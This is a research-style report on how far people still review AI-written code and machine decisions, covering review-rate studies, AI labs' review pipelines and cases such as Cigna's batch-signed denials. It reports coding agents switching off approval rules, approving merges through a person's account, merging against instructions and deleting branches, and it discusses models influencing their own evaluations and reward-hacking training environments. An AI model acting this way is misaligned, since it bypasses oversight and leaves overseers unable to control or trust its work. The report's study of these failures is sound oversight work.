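The share of changes that receive any human review has been much steadier than the number of comments. Among changes without traces of AI, about 79% had a review by someone other than the author in June 2026, up from about 77% in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was 71%. The gap between the two groups disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of pull requests, so a few very busy repositories probably account for much of it.

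For the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter of the study, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. These accounts submit changes in bulk with automated tools, though Bodkin and colleagues did not determine whether AI wrote the changes. Their monthly figures show that the share of all merged changes without a human review rose from 24% to 32% over the same period. Almost all of that increase came from the bulk accounts, and without them the share would have stayed at about 23%. A project could therefore address much of the increase with a rule for those accounts alone.

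Even this decline depends on which repositories the researchers include. Among the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June 2026. Much of the fall to 20% happened because repositories with little review joined the data.

Across the platform of Kodus, which sells an AI review tool, the size of the typical pull request more than doubled and the time to merge fell by 91%, according to the company's *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026). Neither changed much among the 24 teams that were active at both the start and the end of the period. The trend came from new customers, who already worked faster. The platform-wide figures alone could therefore be mistaken for a sign that reviewers had stopped reading.

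### Pull requests written by agents

Researchers disagree most about pull requests that an agent wrote and submitted. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of those merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have often merged agents' work without review at first, then begun to review it as often as people's work.

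Other studies find much less human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests had some kind of review, but AI agents alone carried out 58% of those reviews. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* tracks public projects owned by organisations or with at least ten stars on GitHub. It found a human reviewer for 56% of merged agent pull requests in May and June 2026, and for 46% in July and August.

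| Source | Pull requests | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, agent-written, early 2026 | About 14% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, traces of AI use, June 2026 | 29% |
| Amplifying | Merged, agent-written, May–June 2026 | 44% |
| Amplifying | Merged, agent-written, July–August 2026 | 55% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Agent-written, in projects that also had human-written ones | About 70% |

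Part of this range comes from the choice of projects and agents. In Amplifying's first sample, people reviewed 87.5% of pull requests from Cursor's agent but 33.3% of those from Claude Code. Each sample has fewer than 300 pull requests, so a different mix of agents could easily change the overall review rate by ten percentage points.

Measured rates of independent review also depend partly on whom researchers count as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked for it. Researchers could reasonably count that developer as independent, since the agent wrote the code. But the developer chose the task, may have steered the agent throughout, and wants the change to go in, which makes the check more like an author rereading a draft. In Agarwal and colleagues'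 data, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if these developers count as independent reviewers, and less if they don't.

Agents' pull requests also merge quickly. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of those that merged did so within six minutes, as did 80% of those with no review or comment. The median time to merge for those with at least one review or comment was 2.2 hours. Nobody can properly review a large, unfamiliar change in six minutes, but the developer may have read the code while the agent was writing it and opened the pull request only as a formality. Developers working alone may have no colleague to ask. The quick merges show that no second person had time to review the code carefully, but they don't show that a second person approved it without looking.

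The difference in merge speed between agents and people also depends on the sample. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter, but the difference was negligible across all agents combined.

Counting human comments doesn't show how closely people reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that about a quarter of human review comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an agent, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written pull requests. A reviewer may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully, or may simply be telling the agent to try again. Reviewers can also inspect a change without commenting, so the records miss some human review.

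Reviewers may still be becoming less careful as they get used to agents. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. This fits the pattern in the experiments on rare errors and reliable partners. It is also consistent with the rise in review coverage, because a project can require a human review for every agent pull request while each reviewer pays less attention.

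### Whose approval was it?

All these studies assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found that this was often untrue at his own company, Bashi AI, a three-engineer London startup that builds credit-analysis software. He was the technical lead and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his GitHub account. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code base.

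From 3 October to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code base, excluding those from an automated updating tool, had the required approval and a passing test. GitHub's records showed perfect compliance. But Manji had transcripts of his agents' sessions, which showed that 71 of the merges (27%) were approved only by an agent using his account. In at least 57 of those cases, an agent had also worked on the change itself, though an auditor would have seen one person approving another person's work.

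Manji made some of these decisions himself and told an agent to pass them on, but left others to agents. He kept no record of which he had made, so it is unknown how many of the 71 lacked a human decision. The remaining 192 approvals came from the accounts of the two other engineers. One of those engineers said that AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted his reviews, while he checked their findings and decided whether to approve.

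The agents' speed and access made ordinary weaknesses more serious. One agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, before the tests on six of them had started. Earlier, agents had switched off the approval rule for individual merges, which they could do because Manji's account had permission to change it. In August, a worker agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

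Both engineers said their reviews had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real financial data or unusual values. In one case, a test written by an agent had passed on the company's servers but failed three of the five times the engineer ran it on his own machine. The same engineer twice approved a change on condition that someone fix a related problem first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

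Manji studied his own practices at one very small company, but any company whose agents use employees' accounts could have the same gap in its records, and larger studies that count approvals by account would not detect it. Logs of permission prompts, in which an agent asks before running a command, are as hard to interpret as any other count of approvals.

### What reviewers report

Surveys can cover what the records leave out, such as how much of a change a reviewer understood. The largest is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads at one large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 others there. The table gives the share of respondents who said each problem occurred at least half the time, then the shares who said it had become more or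 less common since authors began using AI to help write code.

| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
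| The author couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". Another said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The survey supports a milder claim. Many reviewers feel they are falling short more often, but most feel this way about fewer than half of their reviews. Only 15% said that changes they wanted to review merged without them at least half the time, and there was no clear sign that this had become more common.

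AI has also made descriptions of code changes more likely to contain the context reviewers need, perhaps because models can easily write them. However, a good description is less reassuring when the author can't explain the code. In the past, reviewers could look less closely at work by a colleague with a good record. Some interviewees said this no longer works because they can't tell how much the colleague has thought about an AI-written change.

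Developers said, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This may be a sensible division of labour if tests and AI tools catch the low-level errors. But Newman and colleagues found that overload was partly driving the shift, and a reviewer who checks only the intent of a change will approve a faulty implementation of a good idea.

Using AI to review code didn't seem to relieve the overload. Most of the surveyed developers had done so, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made it worse. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. They may have turned to AI because they were already struggling, so the result doesn't show that AI made it harder to keep up.

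A smaller survey covered same-model review directly. In a 2026 report by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote (described in Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the report. The 47% may not be typical of the industry, since only 28% of respondents in another 2026 LeadDev report used AI tools for code review at all.

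In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, 82% of respondents also said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. The two figures are compatible, since an agent can review its own work before a person does. When asked how well they understand AI-written changes, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests, so "manual review" can involve much less than reading the code.

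Seventy-four percent of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags, which helps with false alarms but not with errors the tool missed. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

The sponsorship is a reason for caution, since a company selling AI review gains if managers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. But Newman and colleagues found a similar strain, and Chen and Stratton found longer waits without relying on opinions. Newman and colleagues received usable answers from only 9% of the people they emailed, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. In both surveys, respondents had to remember what review was like before AI, and some may not have wanted to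 admit, even anonymously, that they approve code they haven't read.

More basically, reviewers don't know what they missed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people who left a defect in the code were confident in their work. A developer who says that AI has improved her reviews may be right, but she can't know unless someone counts the errors that got through. In the survey Kerner describes, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools use.

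## How AI developers review the work of their own models

AI developers can see errors that outside researchers can't, because they have the logs, the incident reports and the engineers who fixed the problems. They also sell the models and tools they report on and choose which figures to publish, so their admissions of weakness deserve more weight than their reports of success.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviews changes to its own product now that Claude writes about 90% of the code. In November, Anthropic cited the team's results in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) to promote a review product it sells to other companies.

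### The layers of the Claude Code process

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and other automatic checks, and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh session |
| Required tests | Tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge |
| AI code review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding |
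| Security review | A separate pass looks for security problems; an open finding from either review blocks the merge |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two |
| Merge queue | The tests run again with the change applied to the latest version of the code |
| Release | Anthropic employees use the new version first, then it goes out to customers gradually |
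| Recovery | The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off a feature, fix it or revert the change |

Claude reviews and corrects most changes at least once before a person is asked to review them. Human reviewers should therefore encounter errors less often, and they may miss a larger share of them, as people did in the experiments on rare targets.

The tests are the most independent part of the process, because their results don't depend on Claude's opinion of its own code. But if the agent misunderstands a task, it may repeat the misunderstanding in the test. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, warns that tests of small parts can pass while the whole feature is broken. He recommends tests that complete a whole user task, such as buying something, and property tests, in which a developer states a rule that must always hold and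 a program tries thousands of inputs to break it. The bias of the agent that wrote the code doesn't affect those inputs.

In the billing task described earlier, a rule that a charge and an equal refund must cancel out would have exposed the defect. But someone has to think of that rule, and if Claude writes the rules, it may leave out the case its code gets wrong. Osmani also suggests running the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and comparing the results. That works well when the behaviour shouldn't change, but it can't reveal a mistake that was already in the old version.

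In the AI code review, the voting agents can reject findings but can't add any, so voting removes false alarms but may also discard some real errors. If the first agents find 70% of the errors and the voters wrongly reject a tenth of those, the review catches 63%. When the voters are all the same model, their votes are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

InfoQ (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, engineers marked fewer than 1% of the review tool's findings as incorrect. The findings may be that accurate, but the figure could also be low because few engineers checked them. An engineer who lets Claude fix whatever it finds has little reason to mark any finding as incorrect.

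Better evidence that the tool adds something comes from Anthropic, which reports that 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced the tool and 54% did afterwards. Some of the extra comments may be about trivial problems, but probably not all of them are.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer's commentary on the process, praises two of the team's other controls. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team made the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test case, and it changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score.

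Scoring the reviewer this way approximates how often it catches real errors, but the test cases include only errors that someone eventually noticed. A reviewer could score perfectly and still miss a type of error that has never led to a known incident.

### Deciding when a person must look

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, without any increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change can meet the goal even if no one else looks at it. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them.

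Wang and colleagues argue that "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise proxy for risk. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is most likely to catch it. They are right that reading guarantees very little. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the participants who left a defect in the code had checked it and felt confident about it. Testing is also much better than reading for finding out whether a program works on three operating systems.

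The classifier relies on someone having foreseen what could go wrong. A knowledgeable person who reads the code may notice a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a conflict with a promise the company made to a customer. But if the classifier rates the change as routine, it can merge without anyone reading it.

The team limits this risk with fixed rules. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Rules based on which files a change touches are crude, but they work even when the model misjudges the change.

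Meta has a similar system called RADAR, summarised in *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026). A model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and low-risk changes that pass further checks can merge without human review. When Meta raised the cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile of predicted risk, the automation rate rose to 60%. A model that predicts incidents can learn to recognise visible failures, but it may underrate a change whose damage would stay hidden.

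Anthropic also relies on Claude's risk ratings in the security review of new projects. After gaining confidence in those ratings, Anthropic let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch low-risk. This frees its security specialists for more dangerous projects, but they may never see a project that Claude wrongly rates low-risk.

### Fewer reverts per change

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If review had failed, that share would probably have risen, so the drop is good evidence that review didn't fail in an obvious way.

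The share of changes that are reverted can fall even when more bad changes get through in total. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, or 60, the reverted share would have fallen by 40%, but users would have encountered 10 more faulty changes.

The mix of changes may also have shifted. Suppose the team reverts 1% of simple changes and 9% of complex ones. If half the changes were complex in June, the team would revert 5% of all changes. If only a quarter were complex in September, it would revert 3%, even though neither kind had become safer. Such a shift is plausible because agents make it easy to fix small problems that people once ignored. Comparing revert rates for similar changes in June and September would show whether those changes had become safer.

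A count of reverts also leaves out some failures that people notice, because the team can instead switch off a faulty feature or repair it with another change. If agents have made repairs faster, engineers may now repair changes they would once have reverted. If the models improved over those months, better code could have reduced reverts without any improvement in review.

Slow or hidden damage is even harder to count. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that one of its safety classifiers had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Nothing suggests that poor code review caused the gap. But a code change that did similar damage in June could easily have counted as a success in September, before anyone noticed the damage.

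### A second opinion from another developer's model

paddo objects that every reviewer Wang and colleagues describe is Claude, including the agents that vote. paddo also has Claude review code first, but then asks a model from another developer to review the same change. Claude checks the second model's findings against the code and discards those it considers wrong, which is about one in four.

paddo's log covers 597 reviews by second models from 20 September to 27 October 2026. In 51 cases, paddo could match the review to a change that Claude had already reviewed. The second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed in 45 of these reviews, and a serious one in 29. In one case, the code counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. In another, one user could read another user's files.

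paddo calls the log "a signal, not a benchmark", for good reasons. Claude did its reviews at medium effort. Developers changed some of the code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new and not ones that Claude had missed. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only a sample of them.

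The 51 reviews also covered far fewer than 51 independent pieces of work. The second models found 44 serious bugs, but in only about ten changes. The results therefore don't show that Claude misses a serious bug in 57% of the changes it reviews.

Nobody had a fresh Claude session review the same 51 cases again, so some of the bugs may have turned up because the cases got a second review, regardless of which model did it. Claude also decided which findings were real, so the true number could be higher or lower than 29. It may have dismissed some genuine bugs in the code it was defending if it has the same blind spots that led to them.

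paddo's other tests do include repeated runs. When paddo replayed real changes from one code base, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, each at a different effort setting. On another change, no model from any developer passed. These are a few examples from one programmer, but they show errors that persist when the same model tries again and sometimes disappear when a different one does.

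A team can find out whether a second model is worth the cost by having both that model and a fresh session of the first model review the same changes. If the second model finds more problems, it is worth using, whether because it is different or because it is better.

### Asking Claude how the code works

Wang and colleagues also want review to maintain the team's shared understanding of the code. Teams used to learn how their system fitted together almost by accident, by reading each other's changes, as Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review*.

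The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Nobody fully understands most large programs that people wrote by hand, either. It matters more that someone understands each important part well enough to recognise a bad change to it.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, the team's director of engineering, says that engineers with questions about code used to find the person who wrote it, but now ask Claude first. She doesn't think she has seen a commit made without Claude's help in the past four months. She still wants people to review legal questions, security-sensitive code and matters of taste, and expects this division of labour to keep changing as models improve.

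Asking Claude about the code is useful because it can read the whole code base in minutes, while the original author may have left the company or forgotten the details. But the engineer's knowledge of the code then depends on the model. Suppose Claude wrongly tells an engineer that one part of the program never receives unverified data. Weeks later, the engineer may rely on this to approve a change that removes a safety check, even after reading every line of the change. This is same-model review, although the engineer might not recognise it because so much time passed between the explanation and the approval.

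Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why", though one remark doesn't show how common the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much work AI does and how productive their staff are, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these measures tests whether staff understand the results.

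### From reviewing to approving

When Anthropic launched its review tool in March 2026, it wrote that the tool would not approve pull requests because approval was "still a human call". In November it released Claude Approvals, a part of Claude Ship that can approve routine changes if a team's written policy allows it. According to Cornelißen's *Claude Ship* (2026), GitHub had introduced a similar option for Copilot in September.

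Teams can use the findings from Claude's reviews to set the policy on which changes need human review. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode. A team could use that time to compare Claude's decisions with those of its own reviewers. It would learn most by planting errors in some of the changes, since nearly all ordinary changes are fine.

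*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes another new command, which has Claude open a pull request, review it and fix the findings it judges valid. Claude therefore decides whether to accept criticism of its own work, and if it wrongly rejects a finding, the error stays in the code. The command won't commit changes to files that set Claude's rules or appear to contain passwords, so the developer has to commit these by hand. This prevents an agent from using the command to quietly loosen its own rules.

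Companies are also handing over approval of agents' actions during a task. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, according to gu-log (2026), which calls the result "security theater". A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this, but if dangerous requests are rare, there is good reason to suspect that many users stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, uses a model-based classifier to decide which actions to allow. The company needs some protection of this kind because its agents make mistakes. Those recorded in its internal log include deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster.

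### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has a comparable reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. It checks actions that would go beyond the agent's normal limits, not the quality of the code. According to company figures reported in *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026), the reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it sees and catches 99.3% of dangerous actions, such as leaking data or passwords. The high approval rate would be more worrying without the catch rate. How far to trust the catch rate depends on whether the dangerous actions in the test resembled those that agents take in real work.

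The reviewer can also receive too many requests. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, advises users who see too many requests for ordinary actions to change the agent's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. The advice also makes sense for human review, since fewer pointless requests leave people more attention for the rest.

Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers on how little code staff now read. Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. The other, who posts as "roon", said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

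These two people are describing their own work, not company policy, and OpenAI may have stricter rules for the code that runs its products. Staff at an AI company may also like to emphasise how capable its models are. But their statements are more credible than marketing claims because neither makes the company's oversight look good.

Google's figures suggest more human involvement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that about 88% of Google's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This figure measures involvement in producing a change, not in checking it. A developer who tells an agent to try again has steered it, perhaps without reading any of the code, and a colleague may have carefully reviewed some of the other 12% afterwards.

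Anthropic has published a different measure, reporting that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the output. This is not directly comparable with Google's 12%, because Google's figure counts code changes and Anthropic's definition of "leading" still includes a supervisor. None of the three companies' figures measures how often the person involved would have stopped a serious error.

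### Models that help to test themselves

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities and whether it behaves as intended. Models now help to write and repair the software for these tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic reported that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems.

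Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such access to influence its own test results. It also warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

That argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence about the model's goals may come from tests that the model helped repair. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic has acknowledged this problem but not resolved it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford raising a similar concern about how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done themselves.

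The argument isn't entirely circular. Anthropic also relied on its view that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with such goals, and people had used the model for real work.

An innocent mistake could also do harm. For example, a faulty scoring program in an evaluation might record some of a model's successes at a dangerous task as failures, making the model look safer than it is. If the same model analyses the results and finds nothing odd, staff hurrying towards a release have little reason to investigate a reassuring score. They would probably look much more closely at an error that made the model seem more dangerous.

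Anthropic relied mainly on staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had exceeded most of the thresholds on Anthropic's automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule this out. None of the employees surveyed thought the model could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

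A bug in the test program can't directly change expert judgement. But the 16 employees work for the company that wanted to release the model, and they may have formed their impressions partly from Claude's own accounts of its work.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied on this survey. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic had reasoned that if the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers, there was very low risk from it automating any kind of research and development. METR also considered evidence from outside the report, including early measurements of Opus 4.6 on a test called MirrorCode. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, and expected the public version of Anthropic's report to include roughly the changes described in the updated review.

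METR also reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

These reviews add an outside check, since METR's reviewers don't work for Anthropic and, for the sabotage report, saw material that the public did not. But a reviewer who reads a finished report may not find a bug in the program that produced its figures. To find one, someone would have to examine the program or repeat the evaluation with code that neither Claude nor Anthropic's staff had written.

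AI developers still need human judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detected gains in its models' capabilities. In some of their work, researchers on Anthropic's alignment science team use an automated tool to place models in simulated situations, then read the transcripts themselves before presenting examples of harmful behaviour. This protects readers from false alarms, but the researchers will miss harmful behaviour that the tool failed to provoke unless someone thinks to look for it elsewhere.

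### How a missed error could reach the next model

If a model helps build the material used to train its successor, an error in that material can affect the successor even after the faulty program is no longer used. Developers train coding models partly in practice environments that set a task and score the result. Suppose Claude writes an environment that accepts a shortcut, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Another session of the same model reviews the environment and misses the flaw, and a person approves it because every check has passed.

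Training then rewards the next model for taking the shortcut. Wen and colleagues observed a version of this when they rewarded a model for passing simple tests and people became more likely to accept its wrong programs. If the next model also learns to treat the shortcut as normal, it may be less likely to object when it reviews environments for its successor. Training would then have made the writer and the checker more likely to miss the same problem.

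A model's error could pass through a failed review and lead to worse behaviour in the model's successor. This full sequence remains a hypothesis, but parts of it are known to happen. Some training environments reward bad behaviour, though people can create these faulty environments as easily as models can. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove such environments, and that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult.

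Training environments justify more careful review than most code because their flaws can be harder to fix. A team can revert a bad pull request in minutes. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing a flaw that has passed into a trained model requires retraining the model, and that the developer may not be able to detect the flaw at all. Reviewers could therefore start with the cases where a model received a high score and check whether it did the task.

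## Documented cases outside software, and what courts and laws require

Companies rarely publish evidence that their own reviewers approved work without checking it. The public usually learns of these failures from leaked records, lawsuits or a reader who discovers that a reference doesn't exist. These sources can show that an error got through, but they often show little about the review itself, as the four cases in the table illustrate.

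| Case | Who reviewed | Time available | Tool | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's claim denials | Doctors employed by Cigna | 1.2 seconds per claim on average, which Cigna disputes | PxDx, a rule-based matching system | Journalists obtained internal documents |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unnamed AI tool | The opposing law firm found errors |
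| A brief filed in Delaware | Three lawyers, including local counsel | "Last minute", according to local counsel | AI, tool not named | The court found invented authorities |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | GPT-4o | An academic recognised a false reference |

### Denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims for certain tests and treatments. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) list shows which diagnoses justify each procedure. Software finds claims that don't match the list, and a Cigna doctor signs the denials. PxDx uses fixed rules, not a language model, but the doctor is in much the same position as anyone who approves a machine's output in bulk.

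Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, they would have taken roughly 150 doctors working full-time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, according to the monthly scorecards Cigna used to track its doctors' caseloads.

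One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna called medically unnecessary even though it had revealed a deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

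More time might not have helped the first doctor. Former employees said that doctors using PxDx didn't see patient records, and a billing code alone doesn't show why a particular patient needed a test. The second doctor evidently had some of the records and still made a poor decision, so access to the right information isn't enough either.

Cigna had a financial reason to make review so brief. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so the company had often paid small claims without reading them. In 2014 it considered adding a nervous system test to the PxDx list. It was then paying for every such test without review, and it estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim. Under either policy, no doctor would have opened the patient's file. But many states require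 a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a doctor had to sign the denials.

Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. The regulator was responding to the reporters' description of PxDx and had not made a finding about Cigna.

### What the Cigna litigation has established

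Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The central factual question, how closely doctors reviewed claims before denying them, is still unresolved. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients alleged that doctors gave the denials only "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replied that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm".

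Even by Cigna's account, the doctor repeats a comparison the software has already made between billing information and a policy. This could catch a matching error, but it would miss a patient's unusual circumstances if the codes leave them out. Whether it counts as medical review depends on what the insurance plan and the law require.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California mostly took the patients' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage. It examined evidence only on whether PxDx had processed the claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials always produce a particular kind of letter and that these patients had no such letter on file. The three patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that PxDx had not reviewed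 their claims.

The judge dismissed the patients' claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. But he let three patients continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans, and two of them with a claim under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he concluded that an approach in which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. This conclusion helps define an adequate review, but it doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors failed to provide one.

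By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and several of its witnesses had testified, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from 29 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The number can't be worked out from successful appeals, because Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the denials would go unappealed. The people who do appeal probably have stronger cases or more persistence than the rest, so their success rate can't be applied to everyone else.

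### A verdict in 120 characters

In 2025, US government staff used ChatGPT to look for National Endowment for the Humanities grants that related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They pasted in grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters, according to the court opinion quoted by Sidley (2026). The government terminated more than 1,400 grants.

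A sentence of 120 characters holds about twenty words, which might be enough to point a reviewer to a relevant phrase in the description but not to explain a borderline judgement. The staff's question was also so broad that a correct answer might not show that a grant deserved to end. A history project might "relate at all" to diversity simply because of the people it studied. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had answered accurately would miss the more serious problem with the question itself.

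The judge ordered the government to restore funding, Exterro reports. The grant recipients had challenged the terminations as unconstitutional, so the ruling was not a test of how carefully people had checked ChatGPT's answers. The case does show why keeping prompts matters, because without the exact wording the court would have known that staff used AI but not how little they had asked it to explain.

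### Citations that nobody looked up

Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to prove, because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Nine days later it apologised to the judge in a letter filed in the case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al.* (2026). The motion contained AI "hallucinations", which the firm defined as fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and non-existent sources. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found them.

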